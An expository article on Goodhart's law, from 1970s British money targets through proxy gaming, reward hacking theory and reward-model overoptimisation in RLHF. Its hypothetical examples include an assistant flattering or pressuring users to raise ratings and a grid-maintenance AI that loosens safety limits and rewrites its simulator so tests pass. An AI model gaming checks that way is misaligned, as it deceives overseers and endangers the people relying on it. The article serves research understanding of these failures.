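# Goodhart's Law in AI Evaluation by Preferences, Rules and Care

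## What Goodhart observed in 1975 and how it reached AI

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 while working at the Bank of England. Most people now know it in a later form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law matters for artificial intelligence because developers train and judge AI systems on stand-ins for what people want, such as which of two answers a reader picks, or whether an answer meets a list of written criteria. Some writers would rather judge AI by how well it cares for the people it affects. That would require measuring care, and it is an open question whether those measures would stay any more reliable once they became targets.

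### The British money figures

Central banks want to keep inflation down, but prices respond slowly to their actions, so officials look for something they can influence sooner. One candidate is the amount of money that people and firms hold in cash and bank accounts. They hold more when their incomes rise, and less when high interest rates make idle money costly. Economists call the equation that links these quantities a demand-for-money function. If the equation is dependable, a central bank can use the total amount of money to judge how much people are spending, and can change interest rates to bring that total back to the level it wants.

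By the late 1960s Britain urgently needed to know whether the demand-for-money equation was dependable. The devaluation of 1967 had not steadied the pound, and the country had turned to the International Monetary Fund. The Fund put a borrower's planned incomes and interest rates into the equation to work out how far credit could grow. It set the result as a ceiling, and further loans depended on staying below it. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England then set him to test the equation on British data. Goodhart and Crockett reported in *The importance of money* (1970) that the relationship looked quite stable, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that also included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3, largely because officials could trace its movements back to the lending behind them.

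Since 1939 the authorities had limited bank lending directly, almost continuously. The Bank used the 1970 result as one argument for ending these limits, reasoning that if interest rates had a predictable effect on money, it could control money with interest rates alone. After the reform in 1971, bank lending and broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and rates reached 13 per cent in the autumn of 1973. The equation had broken down, as Goodhart puts it, "within a couple of years of being estimated".

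He puts much of the blame on the reform. Banks that no longer faced lending limits competed for business by paying much higher interest on large deposits. At times a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back in a bank. If a firm borrows £1 million at 12 per cent and deposits it at 12.5, broad money rises by £1 million even though nobody has bought anything. The figure is still an accurate count of deposits, but it is no longer a good indicator of spending.

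The banks wanted market share, the borrowers wanted a margin, and nobody was trying to move the money figures. Critics offered the simpler explanation that policy was too loose, and Goodhart concedes that in hindsight it was. The equation for M1 held through the same boom, which provides a partial check on that explanation.

Goodhart was struck by a pattern across countries. Between 1972 and 1974 these equations went wrong in most developed countries, but the worst failure was almost always in whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. *Goodhart's law*, his later account, adds that countries had tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record up to that date, which weakens the case somewhat. Anyone who picks the best-looking of several past records should expect some disappointment, because luck helped make it look best. Some of the pattern would therefore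 have appeared even if no central bank had acted on its chosen measure.

Goodhart stated the pattern as a law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He did not mean it very seriously. In his memoir he calls it a "jocular footnote", and in the later account a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He told the interviewer for Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for it than for "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles".

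The law was already several years old by the time of the Thatcher government's money targets in the 1980s, though people often connect the two. The Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining Goodhart's Law*, for instance, says that clever people used the law to explain why those targets would never work. Goodhart was describing events that ended in 1974, and British governments began to take money targets seriously only between 1975 and 1979, according to *The long road to 1981*, a study of official papers. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reprinted the Sydney paper nine years later, and citations of the reprint can make the law look younger than it is.

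### Hoskin's and Strathern's version

The popular wording of Goodhart's law came from people who study accountability. Keith Hoskin, in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an essay on the auditing of British universities, reworded this into the version people now repeat: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The surrounding passage, quoted at more length in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, is about examinations. Strathern discusses a 1792 proposal to mark every answer with a number, and argues that the more people expect good results, the less the results distinguish one candidate from another.

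Strathern's claim differs from Goodhart's. Goodhart was describing a relationship between two things, money and spending, and his law can hold even when nobody is rewarded or cheats. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example. Officials notice that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and they restrict ring sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so ring sales no longer predict births, although nobody has tried to deceive anyone. Strathern's sentence is about how informative a single measure remains when people know it is a target and try to meet it. It also omits Goodhart's hedge that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, which leaves room for targets that cause some distortion but are still worth having.

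### Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

People often use Goodhart's name for two other ideas from the same period. One came from the American methodologist Donald Campbell, who was concerned with public services. Rothstein (2008), in *Holding Accountability to Account*, quotes the 1979 wording of Campbell's law, which says that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". So Campbell predicts damage to the work as well as to the number. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test, and they taught the answers to particular items on it. The scores stopped showing what the pupils knew, and the pupils got worse teaching. Campbell's law is closer than Goodhart's own sentence to what most people mean by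 Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that it arguably came first.

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is a piece of reasoning where Goodhart offered an observation. Economic models of the time described the next period's economy as a fixed function of the present one:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

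Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave, which economists estimated from past data. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that people's behavior depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If λ stands for the government's policy, then θ is a function of it, θ(λ), and a change of policy makes the old estimate useless. One of his examples is a temporary surcharge on income tax. People know that the surcharge will end, so they spend a larger share of their remaining income, and a model that treats their habits as fixed will get the forecast wrong. Steele considers Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas, because Lucas allows that economists can build people's likely reactions into the model. Goodhart's remark appears to be the older, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime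 achievement*.

### Watching a measure and rewarding it

Campbell's worry concerns measures that carry rewards or punishments, not measurement alone. Rothstein contrasts it with the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory where researchers studied the workers in the 1920s. The workers increased their efforts both when the researchers made the room brighter and when they made it dimmer, apparently because someone was watching. But they had no stake in the findings. When a good number brings money and a bad one brings punishment, people have a reason to improve the number by any available means, including fraud.

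The economist Derek Neal would use one assessment to learn what pupils know and a separate one to judge teachers. When teachers are judged by a test, they coach pupils for it, and the coaching makes the test an unreliable guide to what the pupils know. Rothstein does not conclude that rewards for measured results are always a mistake, either. Some organisations know about the distortions and keep the rewards because they have decided that the benefits are larger.

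### How the law reached AI

The law reached AI circles partly through online writing. *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced it with a story about Soviet factories that made many tiny, useless nails when their target was the number of nails, and a few giant ones when their target was weight. In March 2018, the AI alignment institute MIRI quoted Goodhart's 1975 wording on its blog and added that the law covers more than one phenomenon. The same month, Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the ways a measure can fail into four kinds and remarked that wide use had perhaps made the term ambiguous.

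Goodhart's Law fits AI closely because training a model largely consists of pushing a number up. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further by reward. The model answers many requests, a person or a program scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle then repeats. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", meaning a rule for choosing outputs.

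The goal is what the developers want, such as answers that really help people. They can't measure it directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with the goal. Write P(x, y) for the score that the proxy gives to answer y when the request is x, and G(x, y) for how well the answer serves the goal. Training looks for the policy that maximises the average of P, and G does not appear in the calculation. Optimisation pressure is how hard the process pushes P upward, and gaming means raising P in ways that do nothing for G. The borrowers of 1972 knew what they were doing, but gaming doesn't require intention, because a training procedure makes whatever scored well more likely.

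### Preferences, rules and care

A tenant might ask an AI assistant to draft a reply to her landlord's letter announcing a rent rise. The goal is for her to understand her position and send a letter that serves her interests.

Preference-based evaluation scores outputs by which ones people choose or approve of. The tenant picks one of two drafts, and her choice is combined with many others into a score. Her choice is informative because she knows her landlord and how she wants to sound. But she may well pick the draft that says the rent rise is illegal, because she hoped to hear that and can't easily check it.

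A developer could instead use rule-based evaluation, which checks the draft against stated criteria. The letter should give the date of the landlord's notice, cite a clause of the tenancy agreement, stay polite and fit on one page. The tenant's hopes can't affect the result. But a letter can meet all these criteria and still cite a clause unrelated to rent, or overlook that she has only four days left to object.

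Judging by care means asking whether the assistant noticed what the tenant needed and met that need, and whether anyone answers for it if the advice was bad. Here that might mean spotting the deadline, finding out that her real fear is losing the flat, and sending her to a housing adviser if the matter is too hard. A care measure is an indicator of how well this went, such as whether she says a month later that the dispute is over. Her answer would probably be better evidence of whether the goal was met than her first impression of a draft. But the measure is still a number, and an assistant could raise it by urging tenants to accept the rent increase, since a tenant who gives in has no dispute left to report.

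### Where the pressure comes from

Training is the most obvious source of pressure on a proxy, but selection can also create it. Developers usually have several versions of a model to choose from before a release. Suppose a company has ten versions of the tenant's assistant and releases the one that users rate highest. If the most flattering version wins, flattery reaches the public although nobody trained for it or wanted it. The company in effect rewarded high ratings by basing its decision on them, though it may feel that it was only watching them.

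Competition for users works more slowly and doesn't require a score. People go back to the assistant they like, and a company whose product gives tenants unwelcome but accurate news may lose them to a rival. Where buyers compare published test results, companies have a reason to raise their scores for their own sake. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart writes that public authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. An AI developer that has advertised a score has the same reason to avoid examining closely how the score was achieved.

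## How pressure on a proxy separates it from the goal

A proxy can track its goal closely for years and then diverge from it soon after someone starts selecting or training on it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once, but they do very different amounts of damage. Regressional error makes the highest scores overstate how well the goal has been met, while the others can make any further optimization of the proxy harmful.

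### Selecting for luck

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Choosing the highest scores also favours lucky errors, as it did for the central banks that picked the indicator with the steadiest record. Let M be an output's score on the proxy, G its true value and e the error:

M = G + e

Suppose that G and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. How much of a score of m should we attribute to G rather than e?

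Since the error is unrelated to the true value, the covariance of G and M is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(e). Now take the quantity G − bM, where b is a constant. Its covariance with M is Var(G) − b(Var(G) + Var(e)), which is zero when b = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)). In this model uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so with that value of b, learning M reveals nothing about G − bM, and its average stays at zero. The average true value of the outputs that score m is therefore

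E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

If the goal and the error have equal variance, a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, and the other 2 points are error. If the error has only a quarter of the goal's variance, the same score predicts 3.2.

A company that tests ten versions of the tenant's assistant and releases the winner should thus expect it to do somewhat worse in use than in the test. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable because no measure is exact. It is fairly harmless, though. If the true values and the errors have equal variances, a score of 6 predicts a true value of 3, so choosing more strictly still improves the outputs, but by less than the scores suggest. A developer who knows the variances can reduce every score by the same factor, which corrects the forecast without changing the ranking.

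### Outside the range where the proxy worked

In extremal Goodhart, pressure moves the system into unusual states where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was only an approximation. For example, an analyst fits a straight line to data that look straight over the observed range, and selection then favours cases far beyond that range, where the true curve bends. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so its readings predict storm damage well on most days but badly in the strongest winds, when accuracy matters most.

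*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a simple numerical example. A model answers a request in one of three ways, which can be pictured as drafts of the tenant's letter. It produces a good draft 49 per cent of the time, an ordinary draft 49 per cent of the time, and a bad draft, which perhaps assures the tenant that the rent rise is illegal, 2 per cent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The proxy gives 60 per cent of its weight to quality and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature, such as how reassuring the letter sounds, on which the drafts score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The resulting proxy scores are 0.62 for the good draft, 0.48 for the ordinary one and 0.64 for the bad one.

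Before any training, the average quality is

0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743

A developer who checked the proxy at this point would find it satisfactory. Its correlation with quality is about 0.88, because the bad draft is too rare to lower it much. But the bad draft has the highest proxy score of the three. Gans shows that as training pushes harder on the proxy, with a weaker and weaker penalty for departing from the original model, the model ends up producing the bad draft almost every time. Average quality falls to 0.4.

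Gans's calculation goes straight to that limit. The following extension, which is not in Gans's paper, shows what happens on the way there by using a simpler kind of pressure: the model draws n drafts, and the user sees only the one with the highest proxy score. The user gets the bad draft if it turns up at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. She gets the ordinary draft only if all n are ordinary, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise she gets the good one. The average quality is

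0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ + 0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

With four drafts, the probabilities of a good, an ordinary and a bad letter are 0.865, 0.058 and 0.078, so the average quality is 0.778 + 0.035 + 0.031, or 0.844. The same sum for other values of n gives:

| Drafts drawn | Chance of the bad draft | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
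| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table. Quality peaks at four drafts, because choosing among a few drafts filters out the ordinary letters with little chance of picking the bad one. From nineteen drafts onwards, the user would be better off with a single draft. The proxy scores don't show where quality starts to fall, so a developer who stopped checking quality after the first improvement would miss it.

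### When acting on the proxy changes the relationship

The cases so far involve only selection among outputs that the model could already produce. Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention in the world changes the link between proxy and goal. An engineer might have a perfectly accurate map of where the wind is strong and build windmills there. Enough windmills in one place slow the wind, and the map no longer applies. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any uncertainty or mistake about the original relationship.

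Their other examples come from schools. Pupils who do well on one test usually do well on another, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test technique, pupils differ less in that skill, and a result on one test probably predicts a result on the other less well. A teacher who alters the grades completely breaks the link between grades and learning, and the pupils learn nothing from the change.

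An AI system that people use every day can change the people whose reactions are used to evaluate it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a simple case. A program recommends content, the user says whether they would like more or less of some quality, and the program adjusts. The user's underlying taste is fixed, but their answers drift towards what they have already consumed. The developer chooses the size of the adjustments by running a test that models the underlying taste correctly but gives it ten times its true weight, and so underestimates the drift.

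Across 100,000 candidate settings, test results and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best test result scored 61,099 on the test but 986 on real satisfaction, where the best available setting would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, since the user is modeled as a single equation. But it shows that a test on a fixed set of users can miss what the program does to its users over time, which is the effect that matters most.

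### When other people have a stake in the number

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. In the usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant qualify with "supposedly", British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Other cases are better documented. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites reporting from 2001 on universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. An AI company that tunes its model to a well-known test is in roughly the same position as those universities.

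The other party can also act before the measure is applied. Suppose an assistant looking for advice on tenancy law favours web pages that seem authoritative. This preference is reasonable, because honest pages usually do seem authoritative. But a letting agency that knows about it can make its most misleading pages look the most official. The assistant then selects exactly the pages that the agency wanted tenants to read, even if seeming authoritative and being honest still go together on the web as a whole. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the agency has tied its own goal to the error in the assistant's measure.

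### How large the errors can get

In the bell-curve model, more pressure always helped a little, while in Gans's example it ended in harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute much of this difference to the tails of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. Human height has light tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, whereas wealth has heavy tails, and some people are many thousands of times as rich as average. Formally, a quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

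They keep the model M = G + e, with the error independent of the goal, and ask how strongly M and G correlate among only the highest scorers. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the correlation fades to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. By their approximation, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 stays informative until someone selects about one candidate in 50 billion. The proxy can fail much sooner if the goal ranges from 0 to 1 and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. With an overall correlation of 0.99, it can then become counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 14 per cent. With a correlation of 0.9, this can start at the top 49 per cent.

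To score at least m, an output of true value g needs an error of at least m − g. If errors follow a power law, those that meet this requirement exceed it by an average of (m − g) / (β − 2), where β is larger the faster large errors become rare. A worse output needs a larger error, so if it passes, it tends to pass by more. The top of the ranking therefore fills with poor outputs that had enormous errors. As m rises, average true value first climbs, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without selection.

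Heavy tails in the goal have the opposite effect. If a few research ideas are worth thousands of ordinary ones, and reviewers' errors are modest, a very high score almost certainly belongs to a great idea. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error and the goal both follow power laws and the error's tail is thinner, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. They also prove that errors that depend on the goal can reverse this effect. If the most harmful outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors, stricter selection can drive true value down without limit, even when the errors average zero at every level of quality.

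Developers usually restrain training with a penalty on how far the model moves from its starting point. The distance they use is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the original one, and the sum runs over all outputs y. Keeping a model close to its original does not always protect against the worst effects of a bad proxy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the original model.

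A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so a score above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such a score once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by more than 1. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.013. If the policy instead produces scores above a million once in a million answers, the average rises just as much, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. The penalty is tiny because the change affects so few answers, and since nearly all the answers are the same as before, the policy serves people no better than the original model did.

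Kwa and colleagues proved that the opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. If true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises it without limit. They therefore tested which kind of error real systems have, using two small, openly available reward models (models trained to predict the answers people prefer) with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous case. The best texts the search found gained little and were so improbable that a policy would have had to move far from the original to produce them.

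Experiments have nonetheless found that quality falls as training on such reward models continues. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors in practice are not independent of quality. They describe a hypothetical proxy that scores very good and very bad outputs exactly and makes normally distributed errors only on middling ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, and setting a higher score threshold does not bring in the excellent ones. Light-tailed errors alone therefore do not make a proxy safe. A developer would also need to know which outputs the errors favour, which is hard to establish without measuring the goal.

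### Whether any proxy is immune

One might look for a proxy that no amount of pressure could turn against the goal. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite orders:

P(π) > P(π′) while G(π) < G(π′)

Here P and G are a policy's average scores on the proxy and the goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the goal score.

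Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. It sometimes gives two plans the same reward when the owner prefers one of them, but it never gives the worse plan a higher reward.

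This second reward is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act at random, a robot that cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns nothing and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. More generally, Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can vary their probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same score. The proof covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the total reward is a sum over individual steps. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. A language model is also a random policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next word.

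For a fixed, finite list of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists so long as the policies differ in what they do. A company choosing among ten finished versions of an assistant has such a list, although the theorem does not give a method for finding the proxy.

Nearly every proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but they call that definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach them. A dishwashing robot's reward would count because some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, though no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to what people worry about. Under this definition,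 reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal under some base policy, but optimising the proxy serves the goal worse than the base policy did. Gans's three drafts meet this test, since the correlation starts at 0.88 and quality ends at 0.4, below the original 0.743.

### Capable systems and limited information

A weak system may never find the outputs where the proxy fails. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a system that knows its environment thoroughly and picks the policy that maximises the proxy. In one example, an AI maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits to make outages rarer and rewrites the simulator so that the tests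 still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less able system would struggle to get a code change accepted, and the paper concludes that the danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

They ask how much information about the goal a proxy would have to contain for such a system to be safe. At one end of their scale is a policy that knows nothing about the world or the goal, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless. At the other end is a highly capable system that pursues an arbitrary reward unrelated to what people want, and reshapes the world accordingly. Its expected value to people is V̄, with standard deviation σ. Catastrophe means falling below some threshold V† between the two. If the system is to stay above the threshold, the information I, in bits, must satisfy

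I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2)

D is again the KL divergence, here between two biased coins that come up heads with the probabilities shown. p is the best chance, on average across possible environments, that a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome. It matters because any single safe outcome the proxy identifies will probably be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify a long list of alternatives.

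Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about the goal. A person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion such choices. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger quantities. In their coding example, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

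The case for catastrophe depends heavily on how human values are arranged across outcomes. The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p would stay tiny, assuming that similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But if a single group were as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt", a capable system could nearly always reach it. Then p would be close to 1, and the requirement in the example above would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values divide the world into a few broad groups or countless small ones.

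The result also concerns a system that maximises a reward fixed in advance and based only on outcomes. After training, a model is not explicitly maximising anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it would behave as if it were.

They also have a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy, under some moderate level of pressure, will do better than the uninformed policy, however little information about the goal a designer can convey. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their actual value. In the example of the tenant's letter, drawing four drafts was about the right amount of pressure. The theorem gives no way of finding the right level, so designers have to use other means to set limits on pressure, such as a score above which further increases bring no extra reward.

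### Relationships that survive being targeted

A proxy can keep tracking its goal under pressure. In a blog post, *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), the economist Noah Smith calls Goodhart's 1975 sentence "obviously false" and gives hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less infectious disease. Governments then put pressure on this relationship by requiring food workers to wash their hands and teaching children to do it, and the relationship still holds. Smith makes the same point about petrol. People drive less when the price rises, even when the rise comes from a government tax.

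The hand-washing example refutes the law only if the law means that every regularity collapses under pressure, and Goodhart's "will tend to" allows for exceptions. Hand-washing is an exception because it removes germs whether a cook does it from habit or because an inspector is coming. Pressure on a proxy can advance the goal when the proxy helps cause it, but not when the proxy merely accompanies it, like the wedding rings that predicted births.

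Smith accepts another version of the law, in which financial assets become unreliable as economic indicators once a government tries to regulate them. A successful policy is enough to cause this. A good thermostat makes the boiler burn more fuel on cold days and less on warm ones, so the room stays at 20 degrees. Fuel use then shows no correlation with room temperature, even though the boiler is heating the house. A vanished correlation can therefore mean that control has succeeded, and the only way to distinguish this from failure is to check the goal separately.

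Even for hand-washing, it matters what the pressure acts on. If a city paid restaurants for each wash recorded in a logbook, it would put pressure on staff to fill in the logbook, which they can do without washing their hands.

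## Reward models trained on human preferences

Developers train leading chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a proxy learned from people's choices. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will pick, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, and researchers have measured where that point lies.

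### Turning choices into scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the method to produce short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers began with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Hired workers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one, making about 65,000 choices in total. They agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

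To make the reward model, the team took a copy of the language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number. The workers had supplied only choices, so the team needed a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which treats a choice as a weighted coin toss. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

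Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 point gives 73 per cent.

Suppose 100 people compare drafts of the tenant's letter. Eighty prefer draft A to draft B, and sixty prefer B to draft C. The odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 2, and the score gaps are the natural logarithms of those odds, 1.39 and 0.41. Draft A therefore leads C by about 1.8 points, or odds of 6 to 1. The model predicts that 86 per cent of people would choose A over C, although nobody has compared the two.

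A real reward model must also score answers nobody has seen, so it computes the score from the text. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. If the model gives A an 80 per cent chance of beating B, this loss is 0.22 when someone picks A and 1.61 when someone picks B. If 80 of 100 people pick A, the average loss is 0.50, and any other prediction would make it larger.

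These choices determine at most the gaps between scores. When everyone picks the same draft, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so the data put no upper limit on the gap. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) points out that a reward model can reach the lowest possible loss and still be arbitrarily far from people's true scores. A single number also has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score.

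### Raising the score under a penalty

The policy starts as a copy of the original model, and the reward model scores its answers during training. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − λ · D(π ‖ π₀)

where D is again the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the original π₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

D is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the trained policy's answers. Suppose the original model wrote a formal letter half the time and a friendly one half the time, and the trained policy writes the formal one 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.37. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the trained policy often gives answers that the original almost never gave.

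Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those in the reward model's training data. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model about ten times larger trained only to imitate. But when the team optimised harder against the same reward model, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with their preferences. Training past the point where improving the proxy still advances the goal is called overoptimisation.

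### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Tracing overoptimisation with human judges is expensive, because each point on the curve requires many new judgements and the differences between points can be small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called its score the gold score and defined the goal as a high gold score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The team then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies.

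They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the method behind the table of drafts in the previous section, the policy draws n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the policy itself. The gold model scored the results of both methods but had no influence on them. The team varied the proxy's size, the number of comparisons it learned from, the policy's size and the strength of the KL penalty.

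For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.64 for 4 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by its square root, d. The average gold score R, counted from the original policy's average, fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

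In both formulas, a larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, without deriving them from a theory. But after they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

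d = α / (2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 148 answers. The gain is 0.64 with 4 answers, 1.00 with 148 and 0.66 with 60,000. At d = 4, twice the distance of the peak, nothing is left of it.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β times the peak's distance. Beyond the peak, the gain declines more gently than for best-of-n. At twice the peak's distance, 61 per cent of the peak gain remains, and at about 2.7 times, none does. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

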